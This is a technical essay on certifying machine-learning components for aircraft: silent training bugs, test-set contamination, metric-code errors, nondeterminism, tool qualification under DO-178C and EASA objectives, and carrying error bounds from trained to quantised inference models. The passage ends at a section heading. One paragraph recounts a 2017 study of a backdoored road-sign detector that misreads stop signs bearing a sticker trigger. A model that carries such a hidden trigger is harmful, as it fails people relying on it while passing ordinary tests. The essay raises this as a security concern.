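In October 2025, the researcher Elana Simon described a network whose loss had stopped falling for no obvious reason. On Apple's GPUs, two PyTorch operations failed to save their results when the numbers were stored in an unusual order in memory. One part of the network therefore never learned anything, and PyTorch gave no error message.

If the same bug froze a few layers of the runway detector, the detector might miss the runway in 300 of 10,000 test images. The company would get an upper limit of 3.3% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. That limit would be correct, and the engineers would look for the cause of the poor result.

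Bugs that cause wrong behaviour without a crash or a warning are not rare. Florian Tambon and colleagues examined 1,168 reported issues for TensorFlow and Keras, a library that works with it, and found 77 such bugs that they could reproduce. In 2025, Yuxuan Jiang and colleagues presented TrainCheck, a program that learns rules from correct training runs and raises an alarm when a new run breaks them. They recreated 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. A check like this can keep the company from using up a test set on a detector that was bound to fail, though it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

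A test reveals a training fault only if the fault affects the model's output on the test images. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg showed how someone who controls the training can exploit this. They trained a road sign detector that worked well on ordinary signs but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a certain sticker on it. An error bound calculated from ordinary photographs would be valid for that detector until somebody started putting up stickers. A company that rents machines for training or downloads a pre-trained network therefore also has a security problem, which testing on random images can't solve.

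### Faults that make the guarantee false

The more dangerous faults are in the tools that prepare the data and count the model's misses. Each example below leaves the model's weights unchanged or even improves them, but still produces a false limit on the miss rate.

Splitting the data can go wrong when the data contains duplicates. Suppose an import program loses its connection, restarts, and stores every photograph twice under different file names. The splitting program then assigns 80% of the files to training at random and the rest to the test set, so about 80% of the test images have an identical copy in the training data. Suppose also that the detector has memorised those copies but misses on 0.12% of new images, and that the company must show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 using 10,500 test images with five misses allowed. Without duplicates, the detector would pass about 1.4% of the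 time. With them, it would pass about 87% of the time, even though each remaining miss counts twice because both copies are in the test set.

Comparing a checksum of each file's contents would have found these identical files, but not a copy that someone had cropped or saved at a different quality. Such copies can go unnoticed for years, even in famous data sets. In 2020, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler reported that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, and 10% of those in the related CIFAR-100, had duplicates in the training data.

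**Labelling.** To save time, a labelling tool shows annotators the corners that the detector predicted and asks them to correct any mistakes. The detector is wrong on 100 of the 10,000 test images, but tired annotators accept 60 of the wrong predictions. The company therefore counts only 40 misses and reports an upper limit on the miss rate of 0.52%, when the correct figure is 1.18%. Unlike ordinary labelling mistakes, which often count against the detector, these always count in its favour.

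The code that computes the metric can record failures as hits. On a uniformly grey image of fog, the program that rescales the brightness divides zero by zero, and the detector returns "not a number" for every corner. The metric code counts a miss if the error is greater than five pixels, but under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, that comparison is false for "not a number", so the code records a hit. If this happens on 100 images and the detector visibly misses on 20 others, the reported limit is 0.29% instead of about 1.4%. Counting a hit only when the error is at most five pixels would have avoided the problem.

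**The evaluation run.** Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. During training it uses the average of the current batch of images, and afterwards it should use fixed averages stored with the weights. If the evaluation script doesn't switch modes, each prediction depends on the other images in the batch. The 10,000 results then describe a different function from the one that will run on the aircraft, which processes one image at a time.

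EASA's data objectives cover some of these faults. EASA says applicants should look for errors introduced by tools that clean data or remove supposed outliers, and it wants every operation between the source data and the final data sets to be reproducible. Under objective CM-01, applicants must also keep the tools that transform the data under configuration control, so that an auditor can find out which version produced which images. The code that computes the metrics should be under configuration control too.

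### Why identical training runs differ

Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in training, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of units and may add up their results in whatever order they finish, so the last digits of the total can vary from run to run.

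Training magnifies these differences. In 2021, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen changed a single bit in a network's starting weights. The resulting networks differed about as much as networks trained with entirely different random choices.

The best-known measurements are from 2020, when Hung Viet Pham and colleagues repeatedly trained six kinds of network on three data sets without changing the data, algorithm or network between runs. When they also fixed the random seeds, so that only software and hardware could cause differences, accuracy still varied by up to 2.9 percentage points between runs, and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 points. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% didn't know about this kind of variation or weren't sure it existed.

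Frameworks now offer deterministic modes that fix the order of the calculations, but these modes can be slow. Donglin Zhuang and colleagues measured overheads of up to 196% on one type of GPU and 746% on another. They also found that the variation barely affected overall accuracy but had a much larger effect on some parts of the data. This is consistent with Pham's figures for single classes.

These differences between training runs don't affect a guarantee based on test data, but the evaluation can vary too. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, using settings that should always give the same one. The server grouped requests into batches of varying size, and the batch size changed the order in which numbers were added. After they rewrote the operations to keep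 that order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A language model chooses each word based on the previous ones, so a tiny rounding difference can change the rest of its answer. But in a runway detector, such a difference would usually move the predicted corners by a small fraction of a pixel. If the company can show that rounding moves them by at most 0.01 pixels, only images with an error between 4.99 and 5.01 pixels can switch between hit and miss. The company can count all of those images as misses. If three of them were previously counted as hits, the number of misses rises from 80 to 83, which hardly changes the limit.

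### Processors that give wrong answers

Sometimes a processor calculates wrongly and reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to one processor core. When the core computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53, it returned 0 instead of 156. A decompression program that used calculations like this to work out file sizes therefore treated some files as empty and left them out. The same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such cores in every several thousand machines.

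Training large models exposes the problem because it uses so many chips. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. At that rate, a company that trains a runway detector on eight GPUs for ten days has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of such corruption. This estimate is rough because Meta could count only the corruption it noticed, and a company that rents a faulty machine may get wrong results repeatedly.

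In 2025, Jeffrey Ma and colleagues ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for silent corruption. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and in some runs the loss suddenly jumped.

If a fault corrupts training, the company only gets a different detector to test. Random corruption of the test is also less harmful than it sounds, because it nearly always makes the measured performance worse. For example, if a detector misses on 80 of 10,000 images and a fault reverses one result at random, there is a 99.2% chance that the fault turns a hit into a miss.

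The Facebook fault depended on the numbers involved, so it was not random in this sense. Images of fog contain little detail and compress into small files. A core that failed only for certain file sizes could remove many of the foggy images from a test, and the detector would look better without them. The evaluation program should therefore compare the images it has processed with the full list of test images, and count any missing image as a miss.

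### When a tool needs qualification

Ordinary aircraft software also depends on tools that nobody fully trusts. According to *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, a guide from the compiler maker TASKING, tool qualification is meant to ensure an acceptably low risk that a tool's errors affect safety. The risk may be low because errors are unlikely, because another step in development would catch them, or because they can't affect critical behaviour.

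Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard prescribes. Three criteria then determine how strict the qualification must be:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
2. The tool automates verification and could fail to detect an error, and the company also uses its result to justify reducing some other verification or development work.
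3. The tool could fail to detect an error, but the company uses its result only for the task that the tool automates. A program that runs tests usually belongs here.

Cima and colleagues' summary omits the second half of criterion 2, which makes that criterion look almost the same as criterion 3. The criterion a tool meets and the software's assurance level together determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

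| Assurance level of the software | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A separate standard, DO-330 (ED-215), sets out the work for each tool qualification level (TQL). For TQL-5, the company mainly has to show that the tool does what the company needs, and it doesn't have to examine the tool's inner workings. The work for TQL-1 is comparable to that of developing level A software.

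### Whether a training framework meets criterion 1

The trained weights become part of the airborne software, and a fault in the framework can change them, so the framework meets the wording of criterion 1. Cima and colleagues accept that the learning environment could be classified this way, but think it might not be able to meet the requirements. At level C, the framework would need TQL-3, which requires tests that reach every statement in its code. That would be an enormous job for TensorFlow, and the applicant doesn't have the source code of cuDNN or the driver.

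A compiler's output also becomes part of the airborne software, yet companies rarely qualify their compilers because they test the compiled program against its requirements, and those tests would reveal any compiler error that mattered. Cima and colleagues suggest that the extensive testing of a trained model might similarly change the requirements for the tools used to produce it.

A strict reader could object that the two cases differ, because DO-178C calls for reviews, tracing and coverage as well as tests, and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. The test on 10,000 images then wouldn't count as verification under the standard, and the framework would still need qualification.

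This reading of the text is probably right, but following it would achieve little. A fully qualified framework would carry out gradient descent correctly, but it could still produce a detector that confuses taxiways with runways because of its training photographs. The company would still need the same test. Qualification would help mainly with faults that the test can't detect because they affect rare images, and even there it would rule out only software errors.

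*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes a process that largely avoids the question of whether the training framework can be trusted. System engineers train the network and hand it to the software developers as a set of low-level requirements, so the framework produces requirements rather than software. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so nobody has to trace or review the weights. The process follows the existing standards, but it doesn't make the framework more trustworthy. A faulty weight enters the software as a faulty requirement, and testing still has to find it.

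If the test replaces qualifying the framework, the tools that run the test need closer attention. A program that counts misses would normally fall under criterion 3. But because the company also uses the count to justify not qualifying the framework, an authority could reasonably apply criterion 2, which means TQL-4 at levels A and B. This is manageable because the program may have only a few hundred lines. Two people can write it separately and compare their counts.

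The test also runs the network itself, so it relies on the framework, the driver and the GPU. Here too the company can check the result independently, by running the same weights on an ordinary processor with a different library. This takes far less computation than repeating the training. According to Cima and colleagues, a large detector needs about 10 trillion operations per second to process six 12-megapixel images per second. A processor that performs 500 billion operations per second would process 10,000 such images in about nine hours. Repeating the training would take the same processor about three years, assuming 100 passes through 100,000 images and three times as much work per image.

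Programs that split or label data fit none of the three tool qualification criteria well. Their output doesn't become part of the airborne software, and they don't verify anything, but they can make a performance guarantee false. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) compares DO-330 with DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data, and proposes extending the criteria to tools for data management and model training. The case for the extension is much stronger for the data tools than for the training tools.

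### Objective LM-03

EASA covers the training environment in a single sentence, objective LM-03, under which an applicant must document what "credit" it seeks from this environment and then "qualify the environment accordingly". EASA suggests no means of compliance for LM-03, although it does for most of the surrounding objectives.

"Credit" here means whatever the applicant relies on the environment for. A company that verifies everything on the flight computer seeks almost no credit. It must still identify the training hardware and software under LM-02, but has little reason to qualify them. If the company relies on a count of misses from the development machine, it seeks credit for everything between the stored test image and the final count. If it bases part of its case on the training itself, such as through a stability bound, it must show that the training program ran as recorded.

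This requirement sensibly depends on how the applicant uses a tool, not on what kind of tool it is, but "accordingly" could mean anything from a short document to TQL-1. EASA similarly says that the qualification level for organisations' AI-based tools should match the risk, unless someone fully verifies the tool's output. A training framework isn't necessarily an AI-based tool in this sense, but the same reasoning would suit it.

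The newer documents have not resolved this. EASA's public summary of NPA 2025-07 does not mention training tools, and ED-324, where detailed rules would fit more naturally, is still a draft. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI based* (2026), a set of slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, also lists ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety for industry in general. That standard has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until one of these documents is final, an applicant has to agree the details of LM-03 with EASA case by case.

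### A sign classifier built twice

An applicant can also accept that its training tools may be faulty and design the system to tolerate the resulting errors. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach for a system that reads airport signs through a camera while the aircraft taxis. The simplest version only informs the pilot and needs level D. The version in the study needs level C because it can trigger a warning or automatic braking, for example if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission.

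The system runs two networks side by side, and the team made them as different as it could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, 19-layer core | Faster R-CNN, 50-layer core |
| Training software | MATLAB | PyTorch, in Python |
| Images | From the FlightGear simulator | From the X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two networks, and the team kept the two sets of images in separate repositories. The requirements also call for different hardware. A simple monitor compares the networks' outputs and marks the result as invalid if they classify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network needs to meet only level D for the system as a whole to meet level C, because a fault in one network should show up as a disagreement.

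The study analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It reports meeting 14 directly and four by testing the network models rather than the final code. It justifies the other five by the two-network design, but its detailed table supports this for only four of them, including structural coverage and the tracing of requirements. For the fifth, on how the parts of the software exchange data and control, the table suggests ordinary analysis, which the study didn't carry out.

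The study does not separately justify the training tools, but its design protects against many of their faults. If a bug in PyTorch froze part of the second network, the MATLAB network would be unaffected, and the monitor would keep rejecting the output. The protection is weaker for faults lower in the stack. MATLAB and PyTorch both use cuDNN on an Nvidia GPU, so a fault in that library could affect both networks.

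Using two networks to catch each other's errors also depends on the networks making different mistakes. If each misreads 1% of signs independently, both are wrong on only 1 image in 10,000. If a tenth of the signs that fool one network also fool the other in the same way, a wrong reading goes undetected on 1 image in 1,000. Developing the networks separately does not ensure that their mistakes are independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Two networks trained on simulated signs could likewise fail on the same real ones.

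The published test results are too limited to settle this. The second network had an average precision of 100% on its test images, but precision counts only false detections, not the signs that a network misses. The monitor accepts two boxes if their shared area is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover, so boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half their area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at test images, so those images can no longer cleanly test the complete system. They also report a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. The distribution they fitted has a standard deviation of 0.15.

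A company could get a guarantee for the pair by testing the two networks and the monitor as one fixed function. It would run them together on new images and count only the wrong outputs that the monitor lets through. If there were none in 2,995 independent images, the rate of undetected errors would be at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, even if the two sets of training tools shared faults.

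## Carrying the guarantee to the model that flies

If the company tested only the trained model, the 0.96% limit on the miss rate doesn't automatically apply to the inference model, which may give different corners for the same image. The company can show that the two models are close enough for the limit to apply to both, or it can run the test on the flight computer.

### From the trained model to the inference model

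Converting one model into the other can involve five steps, though their order varies and not every project needs all of them.

| Step | What engineers do | How the outputs can change |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Turn the weights into constants and remove everything that only training needs, such as the gradient calculations | A layer that works differently during training may stay in the wrong mode |
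| Pruning | Remove weights or groups of neurons that seem to matter little, and usually train the rest further | The result is a different network |
| Quantisation | Replace 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit integers | Weights and intermediate values shift slightly, and values outside the expected range are cut off |
| Format conversion | Export the network to a file that other software can read | The two programs may interpret an operation or a default setting differently |
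| Compilation | Translate the file into instructions for the flight computer, often merging or reordering operations | Rounding changes, and a compiler bug can change much more |

Quantisation rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step s. For n bits and a range from α to β,

s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With 8 bits and a range from −1 to 1, the step is about 0.0078. A weight of 0.0137 is closest to two steps, so it becomes 0.0157. Errors like this partly cancel when a neuron adds up thousands of products, but how much they cancel depends on the image.

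The values that pass between layers depend on the image, so their range is harder to choose. In static quantisation, engineers run representative images through the network and set a fixed range from the values they produce. If those images produce values up to 6 and glare on a wet runway later produces a 9, the flight computer treats the 9 as a 6. Dynamic quantisation avoids this by recalculating the range for each image, which takes extra time. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding while the network is learning, so the weights can adapt to it.

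Pruning can leave a network's overall accuracy almost unchanged but still change which mistakes it makes. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs in which removing about 30% of a network's arithmetic changed its error rate from 6.75% to 6.60%. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks with nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals behaved very differently on a small subset of images.

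### The same function, executed differently

Cima and colleagues separate a model's computational graph, an abstract mathematical function, from its implementation on a particular machine. The graph may include a convolution with a 3 × 3 grid of weights, but it doesn't specify the order for adding the nine products, and the order affects the rounding.

Merging operations can also change a model's computed outputs. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0. A processor that does both operations in one instruction and rounds only at the end gets 0.0001. Merging preserves the abstract function but not always the computed numbers, although Cima and colleagues suggest that it may be easy to prove that merging leaves the model unchanged.

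Larger differences arise when programs handle the same operation differently. For example, a layer that halves the size of an image often needs extra pixels around the edge. TensorFlow's usual setting may add them on only two sides, while the usual PyTorch equivalent adds them on all four. A converter that overlooks this shifts the layer's sampling grid by one pixel. In 2024, Purvish Jajal and colleagues studied 200 reported problems with converters for ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the most common exchange format. About a third of the failures involved a converted model that behaved incorrectly, which is more dangerous than a software crash because it can go unnoticed.

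If a converter works in both directions, engineers can convert the model back and compare it with the original. Cima and colleagues suggest this as evidence that the conversion is correct. The comparison would reveal a lost layer, but if the converter makes the same mistake in both directions, the two mistakes cancel and the models still match.

### How close the two models have to be

Let f be the trained model running on the development machine, and g the inference model running on the flight computer. Let d(f(x), g(x)) be the largest distance, in pixels, between corresponding corners that the two models predict for image x. Cima and colleagues list conditions that could link the models, from strongest to weakest. The table shows what each condition preserves, where ε_c is the limit on the change caused by conversion.

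| Condition | Average error in pixels | Miss rate | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) = f(x) for every x | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ ε_c for every x | Grows by at most ε_c | At most f's miss rate under a tolerance tightened by ε_c | τ grows to at most τ + 2ε_c |
| d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ ε_c on average | Grows by at most ε_c | No direct limit | Lost |
| f and g disagree with probability at most q | Grows by at most q · B, if no error exceeds B | Grows by at most q | Lost |

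The results for the average error follow from the triangle inequality. If y is the correct answer, then

d(g(x), y) ≤ d(f(x), y) + d(f(x), g(x))

Averaging both sides over the operating distribution shows that g's average error exceeds f's by at most the average distance between f and g. That average distance is at most ε_c in both middle rows.

A miss rate needs more care, because a tiny shift can turn a hit into a miss. Suppose conversion never moves a corner by more than half a pixel. If the inference model is off by more than five pixels on an image, the trained model must have been off by more than 4.5 on the same image. The company can therefore recount the trained model's test results with a tolerance of 4.5 pixels. If this raises the number of misses from 80 to 120, the limit on the inference model's miss rate is about 1.4%.

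The last row rests on a simple observation. If the inference model misses on an image, either the trained model misses on it too or the two models disagree. Therefore

P(g misses) ≤ P(f misses) + P(f and g disagree)

A small average distance does not guarantee a small distance on every image. If conversion moves the corners by 0.01 pixels on average, it could still move them by half a pixel on 2% of images.

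Exact equality is rarely achievable across two kinds of hardware. A limit on the difference that holds for every input is also hard to prove, because testing covers only some inputs and worst-case calculations tend to overestimate the difference. For example, if each of twenty layers can double a difference, a rounding error of one ten-millionth in the first layer could grow to about a tenth by the last. A company that wants to transfer its guarantee will probably have to rely on the disagreement rate.

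### Counting disagreements without labels

The company can compare both models on unlabelled images, because checking whether they agree doesn't require knowing where the runway is. It counts a disagreement whenever the models' positions for a runway corner differ by more than, say, 0.01 pixels. The exact limit used for misses in the test data also applies to this count. If there are no disagreements in 300,000 independent images, the disagreement rate is at most about 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

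Labelling that many images would take 5,000 hours at one minute each. The images still have to be independent draws from the operating distribution, so each would come from a separate approach. Dedicated flights making six approaches an hour would take 50,000 hours to collect them, but a hundred aircraft already in service, each making ten approaches a day, could record all 300,000 in 300 days. The images must also be new to both models, since a network's outputs may be unusually stable on images it was trained on.

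The company then combines two statements. Suppose the trained model has 80 misses in 10,000 test images, and none of the hits has an error between 4.99 and 5 pixels.

1. With 95% confidence, the trained model's miss rate is at most 0.96%.
2. With 95% confidence, the disagreement rate is at most 0.001%.

Each statement has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. The inference model's limit of about 0.96% therefore holds with only 90% confidence. To get back to 95%, the company can allow a 4% risk for the labelled test and 1% for the comparison, which gives a limit of about 0.97%. The test with fewer images should get most of the risk, because a stricter confidence level raises its limit more.

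A bug that makes the training framework calculate something other than the intended graph doesn't invalidate this argument, because f is whatever the framework calculates. The guarantee transfers as long as the company uses the same setup for the test and the comparison, and the setup behaves the same way both times. However, a fault in the code that counts misses would still carry over to the inference model's limit.

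The disagreement rate works poorly for heavy pruning or coarse quantisation, because the formula counts every disagreement as a new miss. If the models disagree on 3,000 of the 300,000 images, the formula adds about one percentage point to the limit, even if the inference model is right in most of those cases. The company can reduce this addition by labelling only those 3,000 images. If the inference model misses on 300 of them where the trained model doesn't, the addition falls to about 0.11 points.

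### Running the test on the flight computer

The more direct approach is to run the 10,000 labelled images through the inference model on the flight computer and count the misses. Cima and colleagues note that the guarantee can cover the converted model too, because it doesn't depend on where the weights came from. If a framework bug damaged the weights, or a converter shifted a sampling grid, the count would include the resulting misses. The company doesn't have to prove anything about the distance between the models, and the guarantee doesn't need a second statement with its own risk of error.

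The flight computer is built to process live images rather than large stored collections. At six images a second, as in an example from Cima and colleagues, it would take about 28 minutes to process 10,000 images and about 46 hours to process a million. The 3 million needed to show a rate of one in a million would take less than six days. That is short compared with the time needed to collect and label the images, and the company can divide the work among several identical computers.

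The test equipment should feed in the stored images as close to the camera's output as possible, in the format the camera delivers. If a desktop program has already cropped and rescaled the images, the test leaves out the aircraft's own cropping and rescaling.

If a bound is drawn from training data, the company has to calculate the inference model's error on the training images after conversion, and the bound has to cover every model the conversion could have produced. Cima and colleagues point out that conversion may tighten the bound, since converted models are usually simpler. With a million 8-bit weights and 100,000 training images, counting the possible weight settings gives a margin of about 530 percentage points, which is still too large to be useful, compared with 1,050 before conversion.

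Static quantisation carries a subtler risk, because engineers may use test images to set the ranges. They need representative images, and the company has taken great care to make the test set representative. But images used to set the ranges influence the inference model, so they are no longer unseen. The effect may be small, since the images determine only a few numbers per layer, but the exact limit no longer strictly applies. Engineers can avoid this by using training or validation images, which work just as well.

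### Whether one test set can serve both models

The company can test both the trained model and the inference model on the same 10,000 images if those images didn't influence the conversion. The exact limit requires the inference model to be a fixed function that the test images didn't help to choose. If the company claims a limit only for the inference model, that limit needs no correction for the reuse. If it claims a separate limit for each model at 95% confidence, it can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

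Suppose the trained model misses on 80 images and the inference model on 140, which raises the limit to 1.61%. To reduce the misses, the engineers use more precise arithmetic in two layers, then run the test again and get 85 misses. They have used the test images to choose the conversion, so the usual limit of 1.02% for 85 misses isn't valid.

They could have avoided this by listing five possible conversions before the test and dividing the 5% risk among them. The limit for 85 misses would then be 1.09%, whichever of the five they chose. Better still, they could have developed the conversion by comparing the two models on unlabelled images from outside the test set, and used the test set only once the inference model was final.

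Sharing the test set also lets the engineers see exactly which images changed from hit to miss. If the misses went from 80 to 85 because the inference model fixed 40 and introduced 45, the conversion changed the detector far more than the totals show. Looking at those images is a good way to find a fault, but fixing it would require a new test set.

### What EASA expects

Cima and colleagues propose a strategy that combines the two approaches:

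1. During training, carry out any optimisation that needs further training, such as pruning or quantisation-aware training.
2. Measure how well the trained model generalises, and examine how the training behaved.
3. Assess the effect of the remaining conversion steps, mainly for traceability.
4. On the flight computer, verify every property that the company couldn't establish earlier or carry over with enough confidence.

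They also want the company to analyse the differences between the two models in every case. The order matters because pruning a network after its test creates a new network that the test didn't cover. Pruning during training avoids this, since the network is then tested in its final form. The comparison in step 3 also helps check step 4. For instance, if the inference model does much better than the trained model, the test may be flawed.

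EASA's objectives are similar. Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every change made after training and the tools that make it, and validates the change's effect on the model's behaviour and performance. Changes that don't affect behaviour can be made during implementation, but others go back to the learning process under LM-06 so that the test of the trained model covers them.

The boundary between the two groups is unclear. EASA gives the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, as an example of a change allowed during implementation. But it gives quantisation as an example under LM-06, and converting a network to fixed-point numbers is a form of quantisation. The classification seems to depend on whether the outputs stay within a tolerance that the applicant sets under IMP-01. EASA doesn't explain how to choose that tolerance.

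For IMP-06, the applicant first lists the properties that the conversion should preserve, and EASA expects that verifying them will require specific methods, such as formal proofs. An applicant who verifies everything on the flight computer can skip the comparison of platforms (IMP-07), but every applicant has to measure the inference model's performance on the test data (IMP-08) and so can't rely on transfer alone. In a 2024 report, NASA likewise asks for evidence of performance for both the finished trained model and its executable equivalent.

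Besides a low miss rate on the flight computer, IMP-09 and IMP-10 require the applicant to check the inference model's stability and robustness, as LM-12 and LM-13 do for the trained model. The results apply only to the computer that the company tested. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant that changes the inference platform has to analyze which objectives it must meet again.

### Exact and approximate replication

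The draft standard ED-324 puts a written specification, called the machine learning model description, between the trained model and the model that flies. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that the description records the network's operations, their connections and the final weights, but leaves out training details such as the learning rate. Software engineers then implement it much as they would any other specification. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which is based on an interim version of the standard, describes how one model may become several item descriptions.

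According to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, "once deployed, an ML model is software" and is either correct or incorrect. Under this arrangement, "correct" means only that the software reproduces the model's description perfectly, so software can be correct even if the model misses 1% of runways.

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) identifies semantics preservation as the draft's main aim for implementation, meaning that the model keeps its meaning on the final hardware. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which a description can specify that meaning.

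| Level | What the description fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations | The number formats |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result doesn't fit | The order of the calculations |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | How the hardware stores and rounds intermediate results |
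| SL3 | The use of registers, memory and special instructions, and the rounding | Nothing that affects the output |

At SL3, the two models can match bit for bit. A company could try to achieve this by working out exactly what its training framework does and reproducing it on the aircraft, but the result would hold for only one version of the framework. In 2024, Christophe Gabreau and colleagues studied an exact implementation of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, and Valot and colleagues report that bit-exact replication took a lot of work.

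They propose approximate replication instead. The designer sets a limit for each error measure and tests the trained model. Engineers then use the gap between the result and the limit to calculate how far the outputs may move during conversion. For an average absolute error of 0.053 and a limit of 0.07, the outputs may move by up to 0.017. The engineers who check the inference model need only this number and a set of the trained model's predictions, not the labels. The method also provides a way to set the tolerance that EASA leaves open.

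Valot and colleagues tried the method on two small networks for helicopters, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. They compared each converted version with the original on 4,288 samples for the weight network and 2,000 for the loads network. The table shows the largest difference in output.

| Number format and platform | Weight | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
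| 32-bit floating point, embedded PowerPC processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16), server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16, which keeps fewer digits), server | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Largest difference allowed, according to the paper | 0.008 | 0.015 |

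Using fewer bits per number mattered, but moving the model to the embedded processor had little effect. Even a 64-bit version of the weight network differed from the 32-bit original by 0.0000006, because more precise arithmetic doesn't reproduce 32-bit rounding.

The allowed differences in the last row are too generous, though. They come from a formula for squared errors that uses the model's bias, meaning its average error with positive and negative errors cancelling out. Suppose half of a model's predictions are 1 too high and the other half 1 too low, so that the bias is zero. If conversion pushes every prediction 0.1 further from the truth, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. The average absolute error should take the place of the bias. With that correction, the paper's rounded figures give limits of about 0.003 for both networks.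 The 32-bit versions still pass easily, but FP16 becomes a borderline case for the weight network. (The paper rejects BF16 and 14-bit integers for the load network, although their difference of 0.01 is within its own limit of 0.015. Under the corrected limit, rejecting them is right.)

The maximum difference over all inputs may also be larger than the maximum over a few thousand samples. If the 4,288 samples are independent, up to 0.07% of inputs could still produce a larger difference than any seen in the test, at 95% confidence. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model description include a limit on the probability of exceeding the tolerance, but they leave a proof to future work.

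Approximate replication is a practical compromise that works very well for 32-bit arithmetic, but the model still needs to be checked on the aircraft's own system. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under ED-324, engineers have to assess the implemented model's fidelity after the software and hardware are integrated, because they can't verify it on individual pieces.

### A stricter version of ONNX

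A model description is useful only if two engineers who read it would build the same thing. ONNX is the obvious format for this description because most training frameworks can export to it, but its designers made it for exchanging models rather than certifying them. The ONNX specification is deliberately independent of the software that runs the model.

Valot and colleagues conclude that ONNX more or less reaches SL0, although the definitions of some operations lack critical details. It falls short of SL1 because it doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its format. For example, a signed 8-bit integer holds values from −128 to 127, so when a calculation adds 1 to 127, one computer may keep 127 and another may wrap around to −128. If this happened in a runway detector during flight, the two computers could give entirely different runway corners.

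The tools that handle the format add to the difficulty. Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported file before a code generator would accept it. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the main operation in the weight network, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a commercial tool for safety-critical software.

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX, a restricted version with precise definitions. Jenn presented the group's methods and first results in a 2026 conference talk, *W03.3 SONNX*. The group includes Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA, according to Critical Software, which also takes part. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a software repository that grew out of the project, contains formal verification results for a small set of operations.

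Gaillard and Perotto's *W03.5 Performance first, trust later* presents Aidge, an open-source program for putting networks on small computers. Aidge keeps an explicit record of the model at each stage and controls each change to the graph, so that an auditor can follow the model from training to the final code. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information for ED-324 in June 2027.

Precise definitions and verified operations would remove a class of conversion errors, including the disagreement over 127 + 1. They wouldn't catch an exporter writing the wrong padding into the file, because the flight computer would correctly execute what the file specified. Running the original and converted models on the same images would probably expose that mistake within minutes.

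## From an average error to an aircraft safety requirement

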